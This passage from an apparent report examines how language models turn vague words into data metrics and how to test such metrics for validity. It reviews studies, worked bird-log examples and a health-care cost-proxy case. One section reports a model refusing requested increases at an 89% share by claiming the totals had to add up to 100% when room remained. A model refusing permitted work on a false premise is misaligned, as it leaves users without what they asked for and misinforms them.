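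A model may write a different program each time it gets the same request, although any one program gives the same result each time it runs. Agichtein and colleagues therefore have the model write three programs for each topic and average their grades. In the Salvation Army example, one passage gives the year the organization took its name but not the year it was founded. The three programs, all written from the same prompt, graded this passage 1, 0 and 1. Similarly, if the owner of the wildlife log saves her query, it will flag the same birds tomorrow as long as the data stay the same. If she types her request again instead, she may get a new definition.

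Other researchers have used programs to evaluate chatbot answers. *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that programs improved consistency by 15.83% over a model judge, Qwen2.5-14B, and that biased answers won 23.7% less often. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) points out that with programs, the cost of model calls depends on the number of programs instead of the number of items, which matters when there are millions of items.

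| | Rule in code | Model judges each item |
|---|---|---|
| What the user can inspect | The columns, the calculation and the cut-off, if she reads code | The prompt and the answers, but not the standard that connects them |
| Repeatability | Same result on the same data, though a rewritten rule may differ | Answers can vary between runs |
| Comparison with other items | Counts, ranks and percentiles over the whole table | Only with items in the same prompt |
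| Use of meaning and general knowledge | Only what the model wrote into the rule | Available for every item |
| Model calls | One for each rule | One for each item or batch |

A judging prompt can also contain a definition, such as "a rare bird is one that most county birdwatchers see less than once a year." The user can read and correct this definition, but she can check how the model applies it to a particular bird only by looking at the results.

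### Defaults before language models

Earlier programs that answered questions about data in ordinary language also had to interpret vague words, and their designers wrote the rules by hand. Setlur, Tory and Djalali (2019), in *Inferencing Underspecified Natural Language Utterances in Visual Analysis*, describe one from Tableau, which makes charting software. When a user asks "where are the expensive wines?", the program finds the price column by looking for one that holds amounts of money. It then selects prices from one standard deviation above the mean up to the maximum. The user can click on the word "expensive" to change the range.

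Hearst, Tory and Setlur asked 274 people what they would want to see in response to such a question (*Toward Interface Defaults for Vague Modifiers in Natural Language Interfaces*, 2019). Each participant saw a bar chart of someone's grocery spending and one of three questions: which expense "is the highest", which "are highest" or which "are high" this month. They then chose among four views. Two showed all the bars and highlighted either the top one or the top several. The other two showed only the top one or only the top several.

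Participants most often preferred several highlighted bars (56%), followed by one highlighted bar (24%) and the two views that removed bars (20% combined). Even participants asked about the single highest expense often chose several highlighted bars. One explained that the top bars in a chart were "a five-way tie".

Hearst and colleagues based the number of highlighted bars on an earlier experiment in which people had marked the bars they considered tall, so the number varied with the shape of the data. When bar heights fell gradually, with no obvious gap, no view won a majority for either of the "highest" questions. The researchers concluded that a program should highlight the top *k* items, where *k* depends on the distribution, and that a fixed rule such as "show the top five" would often violate expectations. They tested only one adjective, on static charts. Because participants chose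 among ready-made views, the study is better evidence of which display people prefer than of where each person would have put the cut-off.

Highlighting has a further advantage for vague words, because the items just below the cut-off stay on the screen. If the wildlife page colours the rare species instead of hiding the others, the user can notice that a bird she considers rare isn't highlighted.

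A rule for "expensive" can look for a column of prices, but words such as "safe" and "struggling" don't name a scale. Setlur and Kumar (2020), in *Sentifiers*, built a program that chooses the scale from statistics about language. It begins with a large collection of word sequences from Google and calculates how strongly the vague word goes with the name of each numerical column:

PMI(word, column) = log [ *p*(word, column) / ( *p*(word) × *p*(column) ) ]

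Pointwise mutual information compares the probability that two terms occur together with what that probability would be if they were unrelated. It is positive when the terms occur together more often than chance would predict. For "struggling", the program uses it to find columns such as income per person and life expectancy.

The program then chooses an end of the scale by comparing the sentiment of the vague word with that of the metric. "Unsafe" and "earthquake magnitude" are both negative, so unsafe earthquakes are those with high magnitudes. "Struggling" is negative and "income" is positive, so struggling countries are those with low incomes. Without specialist knowledge of the subject, such as the Richter scale for earthquakes, the program sets the upper range to run from one median absolute deviation above the median to the maximum.

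These two hand-written rules can give different results even on simple data. In the list of ten withdrawals from the previous section, one standard deviation above the mean is 120 + 162 = 282, so the rule for "expensive" would select 400 and 450. The Sentifiers rule starts at 50 + 10 = 60, so it would also select the two withdrawals of 60. Both rules are reasonable defaults, but neither is based on anything the user said.

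Ten people tried Sentifiers and could correct its interpretations. Of their corrections, 69% changed a range, 23% added a column, and 8% removed one. This may be because the ranges were the weakest part of the defaults, or because a slider is the easiest thing to adjust. Some of the more serious complaints were about the choice of scale. One participant asked for good places to live, got countries with high incomes, and said this raised questions about gentrification and economic segregation. Another asked which countries were affordable and objected that the answer ignored inflation.

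### Ten words for how much

A language model has no table of rules to read, so researchers have to infer its defaults from its behaviour. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) did this for ten words that express intensity, from "slightly" to "drastically". Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, controlled how a fictional team divided its time among three tasks, whose shares had to add up to 100%. Tabach told it, for example, that architects should spend slightly more time on innovation, and recorded the share it set. He repeated each prompt 30 times in fresh sessions at each of two settings of temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. The experiment had 6,620 runs in total.

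With the temperature at zero, the ten words produced five different medians. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 50% in every run. "Moderately" gave 45%, less than "slightly". The five stronger words gave between 60% and 70%, with "drastically" and "dramatically" both at 70%. The order was broadly what an English speaker would expect, with a rank correlation of 0.845 between the strength of the word and the share. A higher temperature spread the answers out but didn't make the four weakest words more distinct from one another.

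These prompts didn't say how much time the architects were already spending on innovation. Without that information, "slightly more" is hard for a person or a model to turn into a number, so the 50% may reflect a guess about the starting point as much as a reading of the phrase. In a larger set of runs, Tabach included the current share in the prompt, ranging from 0% to 89%, and asked for changes such as a slight, considerable or drastic increase.

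When the current share was 0% or 5%, the model separated the words well. The stronger words ended about 40 percentage points above the weaker ones. At 50% the gap was five points, and at 75% it vanished, because all ten words led to a median of 80%. Over all the starting values, the starting value accounted for 0.782 of the variation in the ranked results and the word for 0.079. (These figures come from separate tests, so they are not shares of one total.)

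Part of that tenfold difference is arithmetic, because an increase from 75% has to end above 75%. The starting value would have had a large effect on the final share even if the model had given each word its own fixed increase. Tabach's separate figures for low and high starting values are more informative. With starting values up to 25%, the word accounted for 65.3% of the variation and the starting value for 12.5%. With starting values from 32% to 75%, the word accounted for 6.5% and the starting value for 88.0%. The result at 75% is also hard to explain by arithmetic alone, because the model added only five of the 25 available points for "drastically".

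At 89% the model often refused to act. It made a small increase for "slightly" and every other word up to "moderately". For "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly" it changed nothing in any of the 30 runs, and for "dramatically" it changed nothing in 29. It usually replied that the shares had to add up to 100%, although 11 points were still free. "Drastically" was the exception, with only two refusals and a median of 91.2%. Tabach suggests that the model took it to mean "as much as possible", which still allowed an increase. Users see a message when the model refuses, but they aren't told that "slightly" and "mildly" have the same effect, or that "drastically" has much less effect because the current share is 75%.

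The experiment tests one small model on one artificial task, and only with requests for an increase. It has no human baseline, and people might also give the same number for "slightly" and "mildly". Tabach chose the order of the ten words himself, so the jump from "moderately" to "slightly" is a mistake only by his scale. He also didn't test a request for more innovation with no intensity word. The model may answer 50% to that request too, in which case the four weak words had no effect.

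### "Many" and "most"

Studies of quantifiers, words such as "some" and "many", have human baselines. In *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Montero, Moskvina and colleagues (2025) showed pictures of 100 black squares and white circles to 240 people in six languages and to five models. Each chose "a few", "some", "many" or "most" to describe how many of the objects were squares, and also estimated the percentage. The estimates make it possible to separate counting errors from differences in meaning. If a model estimates that 40% of the objects are squares and still chooses "most", it has misapplied the word, whether or not its estimate is right.

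The two reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, estimated percentages nearly as well as people but used the words differently. People's use of "most" peaked when they estimated that 91–100% of the objects were squares, while the reasoning models' use peaked somewhere between 51% and 70%, depending on the model and language. Half of people's uses of "many" fell between 40% and 80%, compared with 30% to 50% for the reasoning models. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason first, often chose "most" for less than half of the objects, even though the word literally means more than half.

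The reasoning models' use of "most" is logically defensible, since 55% is more than half. But if a manager asked for customers who buy most of their groceries online and had people at 90% in mind, a filter that let in everyone above 50% would surprise her. The human peak is partly a product of the task, because the options didn't include "nearly all", so someone who saw 95 squares had no better word than "most".

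Montero and colleagues asked for a word to fit a picture, whereas a filter needs a number for a word. A model may not use the same standard for both tasks. In *VAQUUM*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2025) collected 20,300 ratings from 203 people of how well statements such as "There are many apples in the image" fit a set of photographs. They then tested models in several ways, including measuring how probable each statement was as the model's own description and asking the model to rate the statement's accuracy. The results were inconsistent across methods, and the researchers suggest that producing a vague quantifier and judging one rely on different processes.

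The wording of the prompt also affected the results. When Wong and colleagues asked models to describe the amount of apples, the probabilities from LLaVA-OneVision, one of the better models in the test, correlated with people's ratings for "many" at 0.52. When they asked for a description of the image in general, the resemblance to human judgements disappeared. All the models in both studies are now old, so the exact percentages may not hold for current ones. Still, the inconsistency between methods is a reason not to assume that a model will apply the same standard when it writes a filter for "many" as when it judges each case itself.

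### What models find interesting

When a model judges items one at a time, nobody has to name a scale, and the model may use a different scale from the one in the request. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) found an example in mathematics. They asked 63 people with some college mathematics to rate competition problems from 0 to 100 for interest and difficulty. Twelve language models rated the same 18 problems.

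The best models predicted people's average ratings of interest about as well as other people did. R², the share of variation in one set of ratings that another set can account for, ranged from 0.48 to 0.78 between models and people. It was 0.72 between two halves of the human group.

A typical person's ratings for interest and difficulty had an R² of 0.47, which means that people found some hard problems dull and some easy ones interesting. For the reasoning models, R² was 0.9 or higher, so their interest ratings nearly duplicated their difficulty ratings. A teacher who asked one of these models for the most interesting problems in a collection would largely get the hardest ones. She couldn't tell this from the interest ratings alone, but she could find out by asking for difficulty ratings as well.

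Repeated ratings from most of the models also varied much less than ratings from different people. For each problem, Mishra and colleagues calculated how many points the ratings would have to move, on average, to turn one group's spread of ratings into another's. The distance was 9.5 points between two halves of the human participants, 12.4 between people and Mistral 7B, and 21.9 between people and OpenAI's o3. A pool of four models, including those two, came as close to the human spread as the two halves of the human group did to each other. A single model can therefore match the average opinion without showing how much people disagree, which is useful information when a word is vague.

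The models' reasons also differed from people's. The researchers asked 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad how important various factors, such as a simple and elegant statement, were in making a problem interesting. The contestants' answers for each factor ranged from "not important" to "very important", but most of the models used only one or two of the available levels for a given factor across 50 runs each.

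The models that best matched human interest in the competition problems were not clearly better than the others at matching people's ratings of new problems written by language models. On the new problems, even the closest model had a correlation of only 0.34 with people's ratings.

### What models treat as important

A user who can't inspect the standard a model judges by might ask the model to state it. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the answer would be accurate. The researchers had 13 models summarize medical abstracts, sections of scientific papers and meeting transcripts in 200 words, then 100, 50, 20 and 10. They took the information that remained in the shortest summaries to be what a model treats as most important. They tracked this information with questions that a summary might answer,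 such as what treatment a trial used, and also asked models to rate the importance of each question directly.

The rankings of questions implied by the models' summaries were very stable, with an average correlation of 0.98 across repeated runs. The models' direct ratings were much less consistent, at 0.45, and their correlation with the summary rankings was only 0.33. GPT-4o mini had the highest correlation between the two, at 0.56. In one example from the medical abstracts, a model rated the importance of the statistical results 4 out of 5 and three physicians all rated it 5, but the summaries implied a rating of 2.5.

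These models had a definite standard of importance but could not describe it well. Their explanations read plausibly, which makes this worse for a user who relies on them. She can check the model's description against the code if the metric is a coded rule, but has to check it against a sample of the judgements if the metric is a judging prompt. However, the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the larger ones described themselves better.

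Trienes and colleagues also compared the models with 18 experts. The average correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.32 for the models' stated ratings and 0.24 for their behaviour. In some fields, the experts didn't agree much with each other. The correlation between their ratings was 0.60 for meetings but 0.16 for the discussion sections of astrophysics papers, where there may be no common standard for a model to match.

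A more recent study, *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026), is more favourable to the models. Nakayashiki and Watanabe used data from their company, Glasp, whose users highlight passages on web pages. They collected 120 documents, each with highlights from at least 12 readers, and asked models to rank the sentences by importance. Readers tend to highlight long sentences near the beginning, so a program could score well by choosing those regardless of content. To prevent this, the researchers compared each popular sentence with others of similar length and position in the same document.

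GPT-5.4 kept 38.4% of the sentences that many readers had highlighted, but only 19.9% of comparable sentences. On the documents that allowed the comparison, it predicted the crowd's choices about as well as a single reader did, and Claude Opus 5 scored somewhat higher. A 1958 method that looks for clusters of frequent words achieved nearly half of GPT-5.4's advantage without a language model.

The two studies differ too much to show that newer models have a more human sense of importance. Experts rating questions on a scale are doing a different task from readers marking sentences for their own use. Nakayashiki and Watanabe don't resolve the conflict, and they don't treat highlights as a record of what is objectively important. A student might highlight a definition she needs to memorize and skip the main argument because she already understands it.

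For anyone who writes judging prompts, the most useful result is that a change in wording altered the model's performance by a factor of about two. When GPT-5.4 was asked to rank sentences by importance for shortening the document, its advantage over comparable sentences was 0.158. When it was asked which sentences a typical reader would highlight, the advantage was only 0.074, even though this prompt described the goal more literally. The wording of a judging prompt is therefore part of the metric, and a user who sees only the final ranking doesn't know which wording produced it.

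### Where the defaults come from

A hand-written default can be traced to its designers, who chose, for example, to start "expensive" at one standard deviation above the mean. Nobody has a comparable explanation for why Claude Haiku 4.5 turns "slightly more" into 50%, or why reasoning models rate hard problems as interesting. The experiments record only a model's inputs and outputs. They show that the word, the current value and the phrasing of the question all affect the number, but not which part of training is responsible.

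Tabach offers three conjectures about why the model gives 50%. The figure may be common in the training data as a default share. Preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that evaluators like, may reward moderate answers. Or the model may give the midpoint because it is the least committal answer when the size of the change is unclear. More than one of these explanations could be true, and his experiment can't distinguish between them.

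Tabach also noticed a possible effect of round numbers. When the current share was 10%, 25% or 50%, the new share tended to be round as well, such as 15% or 30%. When it was 18%, 32% or 53%, the model made increases such as 13.6 or 16.4 points. This suggests that the model copies the precision of the number in the prompt. If so, the model might set a threshold at 5 or 4.7 depending on how precisely the user wrote another figure. Tabach saw the pattern in a chart and did not test it statistically.

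Montero and colleagues have a different hypothesis for quantifiers. They suggest that language models learn a word from the words around it, which works well for "apple" but less well for "most", since "most" can appear in a sentence about anything. They add that reasoning models are trained on problems with a single correct answer, which doesn't teach the models how even one speaker's use of quantifiers varies. This would fit the narrow ranges in their data, but they did not test it either.

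Nakayashiki and Watanabe tested one possible explanation. Glasp displays popular highlights on public web pages, so the models might have memorized them during training. If so, both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 should have done better on documents with older highlights. Only one did, and the differences were small, so the researchers found no evidence of memorization. They call the test weak because an old document can have recent highlights.

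A stronger test of the conjectures about training would be to run the same prompts on one model before and after preference training, with and without the intensity word. If "slightly more" already produced 50% before preference training, that training could not be the original cause. If a plain request for more also produced 50%, the number would be weak evidence of how the model interprets "slightly".

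## Testing whether a generated metric measures the concept

A user can test a metric without knowing why a model chose it, but she first has to decide what would count as a failure. The assistant may have made an error by choosing a metric that no reasonable speaker could have meant by the request, such as one that counts the misspelling "robbin" as a new species on a wildlife page. Or it may have chosen a reasonable reading of the request that doesn't suit her, such as flagging birds that are new to her own log when she meant birds that are new to the county.

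Once someone notices an error, an assistant can fix it without learning more about what the user wants. An open choice between definitions depends on her purpose, and once she explains it, some definitions that were defensible become errors. After she says that "rare" means scarce in the county, the number of rows in her log is only a proxy, a quantity that stands in for one that is harder to measure, and it may be a bad proxy.

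People can't agree on whether a metric measures a concept until they agree on what the concept means. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the example of aggressiveness. One psychologist might include repressed hostility, while another uses the word only for open assaults. Evidence that convinces the first psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness will then convince the second that it doesn't.

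### Validity without a correct answer

Psychologists often have no accepted standard against which to check a test. They can't, for example, compare scores on an anxiety test with people's true amounts of anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl proposed checking the test against everything else that people believe about anxiety. In their hypothetical example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure anxiety, but it might instead measure academic ambition. The scores also correlate at 0.45 with how tense the students seem to their fraternity brothers, and hardly at all with their career aims, which makes ambition the less likely explanation.

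The paper's term for such a web of expected relationships is "nomological network". "Rare" has a loose one. If a species is rare, other birdwatchers in the county should seldom see it, and the county's bird recorder should be more likely to ask for evidence of a sighting. What time the user gets up should have no bearing on whether a species is rare.

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, adds that validity is a property of the interpretation of a score, not of the test itself. The number of rows in the log is an excellent measure of how often the user recorded a bird but may be a poor measure of how scarce the bird is in the county. Messick describes two main threats to an interpretation. A measure can leave out part of the concept, or it can pick up something outside the concept, as when a test of subject knowledge is so hard to read that poor readers get low scores.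 The log has both problems, because its counts depend on where and when the user walks.

### Testing the rare-species filter

Suppose the page flags birds with fewer than five rows in the log, and the user wants to know which birds are scarce in the county. The quickest test is to look at the list and see whether it seems right. Wallach and colleagues call this face validity, and anyone can assess it. An assistant could print the flagged species next to those that just missed the cut-off, and it should know enough about birds to notice if a common one, such as the robin, is flagged. However, a good metric can look odd. Cronbach and Meehl point out that a rising column of mercury doesn't look like a measure of heat, yet thermometers turned out to be better than the human sense of temperature that people first used to check them.

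Content validity depends on whether the definition covers the important parts of the concept and whether the code follows the definition. Checking the definition often requires someone who knows the subject. Wallach and colleagues imagine a team that defines demeaning text by a list of linguistic patterns. People with disabilities might object that the list omits calling them "inspirational", which an outsider could easily miss. Similarly, the owner of the log knows that she never walks after dark, so a low count for an owl means little. An assistant can check the code against the definition by itself. For example, it can notice that the definition refers to different days but the query counts rows.

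#### Comparing the metric with other measures

A convergent test compares a metric with another measure of the same concept, while a discriminant test compares it with something it isn't supposed to measure. The table gives invented figures for six birds, including the distance at which someone on a daytime walk would notice each one.

| Species | Rows in her log | Share of county checklists | Noticeable from |
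|---|---|---|---|
| Mute swan | 120 | 25% | 600 m |
| Robin | 90 | 85% | 50 m |
| Grey heron | 60 | 30% | 400 m |
| Wren | 25 | 70% | 30 m |
| Goldcrest | 6 | 40% | 15 m |
| Tawny owl | 2 | 20% | 10 m |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two columns put the species in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. For *n* species without ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

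Here *d* is the difference between a species' ranks in the two columns. For the log and the county checklists, the squared differences add up to 26, so the correlation is 1 − 156/210, or 0.26. For the log and the distances, they add up to 2, and the correlation is 0.94. The number of rows therefore reflects how easy a bird is to notice much more than how often people find it in the county. The filter flags only the tawny owl, which also comes last on the county checklists, so the user couldn't have discovered the problem from the flags.

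When two measures correlate poorly, Cronbach and Meehl note, the fault could lie in either measure or in the idea of the concept that led people to expect agreement. A high correlation can also mislead. If most county checklists come from daytime outings, the checklists and the log will both make owls look scarcer than they are. Agreement is stronger evidence when the two measures work differently, for instance if one comes from sound recorders that run overnight.

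#### Predicting an outside outcome

The user could apply the filter to her records up to last December and then see which of this year's records the county recorder questions. If the recorder asks for evidence of 12 out of 20 flagged birds and 3 out of 200 others, the flags predict requests for evidence, which people expect to be more common for rare birds.

A perfect match would be suspicious, though. Cronbach and Meehl describe a scale of attitudes to the church whose developers checked that churchgoers and other people got different scores. Finding no difference would have cast doubt on the scale, but some overlap was likely, since people go to church for various reasons. Similarly, a recorder may question a common bird because someone reported it in the wrong season. A filter that predicted every such query would measure how doubtful a record is, not only how scarce the species is.

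#### Reliability

A reliable metric gives the same answer when nothing relevant has changed. A saved query gives the same flags when rerun on the same records, but its flags can still be unstable from year to year. Suppose the user records a species five times a year on average and the sightings are independent. Under a Poisson distribution, the usual model for such counts, she will have fewer than five records in 44% of years. With an average of ten, the figure is 3%. Flags for species near the cut-off are therefore partly random, even though the rule is exact.

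Cronbach and Meehl say that the concept determines whether scores should stay the same over time. For example, a filter for surprising bird records should flag a swallow seen in England in January but not one seen in summer, when swallows are common.

The 2026 paper *Reproducibility is not construct validity* warns against relying on consistency when a language model makes the judgements. It argues that a model's labels count as measurements only if validation shows they follow the intended concept and not the model's prior assumptions. For example, a model that assumes all owls are rare will consistently flag even common species.

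#### Consequences

The last test concerns what happens when people use the results. Suppose the page is public and photographers crowd around the nest of a flagged bird. The flag may be accurate, in which case the problem is whether to publish the location. But if the page sends the recorder forty reports of common owls, the harm comes from a bad measure. Messick insists on separating these cases because better measurement can solve only the second.

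#### What an assistant can test alone

| Test | What the assistant can do unaided | What it needs from the user or an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Look for absurd results and near misses | Her reaction to the list |
| Content validity | Check the code against the written definition | What "rare" should cover |
| Convergent and discriminant validity | Calculate correlations with other columns or public data | Which relationships to expect |
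| Outside outcome | Compare flags with later events, if it has the data | An outcome that matters to her |
| Reliability | Rerun the metric, resample the log or reword a judging prompt | Which changes ought to alter the answer |
| Consequences | List possible harms | What she will do with the flags |

The assistant can do most of the calculation, but the user has to supply the standard for judging the result. *The Measurement Revolution?* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about economics. A model can draft many definitions of a concept such as economic policy uncertainty and, with little effort, measure what each one implies, but it cannot determine which definition answers the research question.

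They also see a danger in this abundance. When computing became cheap in the 1990s, economists could run thousands of versions of a statistical analysis and needed principled ways to choose among them. Easy measurement creates the same problem earlier, when a concept is being defined. An assistant that tries twenty definitions of "rare" and keeps the one with the highest correlation may have found one that fits by luck. Testing that definition on records not used to select it would help reveal this.

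Researchers who use language models to measure things often skip most of these tests. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) reviewed such work and found that it mostly tested convergent validity. For eight measurement tasks in six papers, the researchers reported no validation. Researchers usually compare the model's labels with human ones and report how often they agree. *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* (2026) objects that agreement doesn't show whether the model applied the concept. For example, a model that flags brightly coloured birds might agree with an expert about which birds are rare if the rare ones in the sample are all brightly coloured, but it would miss a rare brown bird.

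### Queries that run and miss the concept

In *Exploring the Semantic Gap in Agentic Data Systems*, Mahmud and Kandogan (2026) counted how often an assistant's queries run successfully but calculate the wrong thing. They wrote 250 typical analyst requests in finance, human resources and public safety, and kept the 236 that could be answered from the data. The finance data came from BIRD, a widely used text-to-SQL benchmark. The human resources data came from a company, and the public safety data covered motor vehicle collisions in New York City.

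An assistant built on GPT-4o wrote and ran a query for each request. It could see the database's structure, column descriptions, summary statistics and sample values. The researchers then read each query and its result, and counted a failure if the query was valid and ran successfully but reflected a different interpretation from the one in the request. They judged 83 queries appropriate and found 153 failures (65% of the requests), which they sorted into five types.

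| Type of failure | Share of failures | Request | What the query did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative grounding | 28% | Severe collisions | Selected collisions with ten or more people injured |
| Process reasoning | 26% | Sustained negative balance | Selected any balance below zero |
| Policy grounding | 19% | Reportable incidents | Inferred a severity threshold from the data |
| Role confusion | 14% | Most demanding job titles | Ranked titles by the number of postings |
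| Quantitative reasoning | 13% | Highest fatality rate | Ranked places by total deaths |

A query fails comparative grounding when it uses an arbitrary fixed number for a word that depends on comparison, such as "severe." If a user asks for severe collisions and the query returns only those with at least ten injuries, nothing in the request supports that threshold. The rule also lacks content validity because it ignores deaths, so it would miss a crash that killed three people and injured two.

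A failure of process reasoning occurs when the request describes something that develops over time but the query checks only a single record. One negative balance does not show that an account was overdrawn for a sustained period, because the overdraft may have lasted only an afternoon. In another failure of this type, the assistant was asked for recurring overdraft cycles but checked only for one negative balance.

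Policy grounding is different because the right definition exists outside the data. A regulation or a company's rules determine whether an incident is reportable. A threshold based on the distribution of past incidents might seem statistically reasonable but be unrelated to the legal duty to report.

Role confusion means treating a column as evidence for something it doesn't measure. The number of postings measures how often employers advertise a job, not how hard the job is or what qualifications it requires. The mistake may come from reading "demanding" as "in demand". A reader would notice it at once if the page described the ranking in words.

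Quantitative failures involve faulty arithmetic on the right columns. A junction with six deaths in 3,000 collisions has more deaths than one with three in 300, but a lower fatality rate per collision, 0.2% compared with 1%. Another query calculated the total repayment on a loan as the amount borrowed plus all the monthly payments. For a loan of 12,000 repaid in twelve instalments of 1,100, this gives 25,200. The borrower pays 13,200, since the instalments already include the 12,000.

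Mahmud and Kandogan ran two checks on questions from BIRD to see whether the problem extended beyond their own requests. In the first, 19 of 31 finance questions (61%) failed. The second used 145 questions that BIRD's developers had labelled "challenging", drawn from 11 databases. Fifteen produced no usable query, and 88 of the remaining 130 (68%) failed.

#### How much the count can support

The results come from a single assistant and an old model, GPT-4o. Current models might well avoid the repayment mistake or interpret "sustained" as referring to a period, so the percentages do not estimate how often today's assistants fail. The percentages also depend on the mix of requests, which the researchers chose to reflect realistic analytical work but did not sample from real users.

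A more lasting problem is that the researchers themselves decided what each request meant. They report no independent judges and no measure of how often two people would agree. Some requests, such as the one for a sustained negative balance, leave little room for disagreement. For others, a query they counted as a failure may have used a defensible definition other than theirs.

For "unusually large withdrawals", for example, the assistant selected withdrawals above 10,000, and the researchers propose selecting those above the mean plus two standard deviations. Their rule adapts to the data, but it is one choice among several. With the ten withdrawals discussed earlier, it misses the withdrawal of 400 that a rule based on the median catches. It isn't clear whether the researchers would have counted the median rule as correct if the assistant had written it. Their correction for the fatality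 rate, deaths divided by collisions, is also only one option. It measures how deadly collisions are once they happen, but a driver choosing a route would probably want deaths per vehicle that passes through.

Most of the doubtful cases probably belong to comparative grounding, which accounts for about 43 of the 153 failures. Even if all of those queries were defensible, about 110 failures would remain, or 47% of all requests. The study is therefore good evidence that this assistant often wrote working queries for the wrong concept, though the exact rate depends on how generous the judge is.

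### When cost stood in for need

The examples so far involve mistakes that a careful reader could find in the code. A proxy can also be plausible and accurate by the usual standards but still wrong for its purpose. The standard example comes from American health care and doesn't involve a language model. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that helped health systems choose patients for programmes offering extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments.

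The software gave each patient a risk score. The health system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The score was supposed to reflect complex health needs, but the developers had trained the algorithm to predict medical costs. Using costs seemed sensible because sick people generally cost more to treat and insurers already have the figures.

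The score worked as a predictor of costs. Obermeyer and colleagues had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so a test that compared predicted costs with actual costs would have found almost no racial bias.

The comparison with health gave a different result. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. This gap arose because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of costs made Black patients look healthier than they were. Possible causes of the lower costs include difficulty in getting to appointments, less trust in doctors and discrimination.

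To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated a selection in which Black and White patients at the threshold were equally sick. They replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new algorithms that differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted total costs, 21.0% when it predicted the costs of emergencies and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. All three algorithms performed reasonably well on each other's targets, so someone comparing only their overall accuracy would have seen little sign of how much the choice of target mattered.

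When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. At the same risk scores, Black patients in this dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the algorithm instead predicted a combination of health and cost from the same input data, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Obermeyer and colleagues call cost a reasonable choice for a programme that aims partly to save money. But it was a bad proxy for finding the patients with the greatest medical needs, and its strong overall correlation with health helped to hide this. The wildlife log could have a similar problem. Because most birds are active by day, its counts might correlate well with county checklists across all species but be badly wrong for owls. To check, the user would need to compare the log with the checklists for night birds separately.

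A proxy can also become less accurate once people try to score well on it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Cronbach and Meehl discuss how coaching affects intelligence tests. If coaching improves both a pupil's score and her schoolwork, the test is still measuring something useful, but if it improves only the score, the test is a poor measure of intellectual ability. Similarly, if a bird club gave a prize for the most rare species in a member's log, a member could keep a bird "rare" by not recording the fifth sighting, which would make the count a less accurate measure of the rare species they had seen.

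### Recording the definition and its limits

A user needs the definition to run these tests or have someone else run them. Wallach and colleagues recommend that measurements always come with a clear description of the concept, the instrument and the checks on its validity. AI researchers write "model cards", which describe a trained model's performance and intended uses, and several groups have proposed something similar for metrics.

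*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) contains 45 questions about language models that act as judges. They are divided among five cards, which cover the context, the criteria, early trials, the final prompt and model, and the evaluation of the judge. Some questions are technical, such as which version of the model produced the scores. Others apply equally to a metric written in SQL. The criteria card includes questions about what someone is trying to evaluate, what the criteria miss, whose values they contain, and whether anyone should evaluate the concept at all.

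They also advise testing a judge on a small sample of random and deliberately difficult cases before using it on everything. For the wildlife page, the difficult ones might be an escaped parrot, a bird the user heard but didn't see, and a common species far outside its season. People often find it easier to say what a judge must not do than to describe perfect behaviour, so Chehbouni and colleagues suggest turning unacceptable results into tests. A user could state a definite requirement, such as "Never flag a robin", without having a cut-off in mind.

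The cards draw on established advice about measurement, but the paper reports no test of whether filling them in leads to better metrics. Answering 45 questions would also be too much work for a hobby log. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026), a proposal for metrics that score explanations of AI systems, has a section that would suit smaller jobs better. In it, researchers record the metric's name, the properties it measures and the kind of evidence behind it, which could be an automatic calculation, a user study or a test with experts in real conditions. This is meant to stop researchers from drawing conclusions about people from a purely technical score.

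Documentation can fail because the people who need it can't read it. *MERCI Cards* (2026) describes records of how a system for a high-stakes field was developed. It acknowledges that the lawyers and advocates such a system is meant to help could not readily use the card to decide whether the system was ready, and would also need a plain summary. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes showing the same evidence in different forms to different kinds of readers. *MERCI Cards* also notes that a record of poor agreement between reviewers doesn't explain its cause, which may be ambiguous instructions, inadequate training, or real disagreement among experts.

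Companies can also store definitions where an assistant will use them. A semantic layer sits between a database and its users and describes what the columns mean and how the tables fit together. *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (2026) reports that the quality of this layer strongly limited its assistant's accuracy, and that adding missing descriptions improved the results. Mahmud and Kandogan suggest storing comparison groups, policy criteria and rules for combining figures in a similar way. If a bank stores its definition of a reportable transaction this way, the assistant doesn't have to infer one from the data. But a stored definition can be wrong for a new purpose, and the assistant will then repeat the mistake each time.

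For the wildlife page, a few lines next to the list would be enough:

```
Rare: recorded on fewer than five days in the past three years
Data: this log only
Purpose: choosing records to send to the county recorder
Known gap: no walks after dark, so owls look rarer than they are
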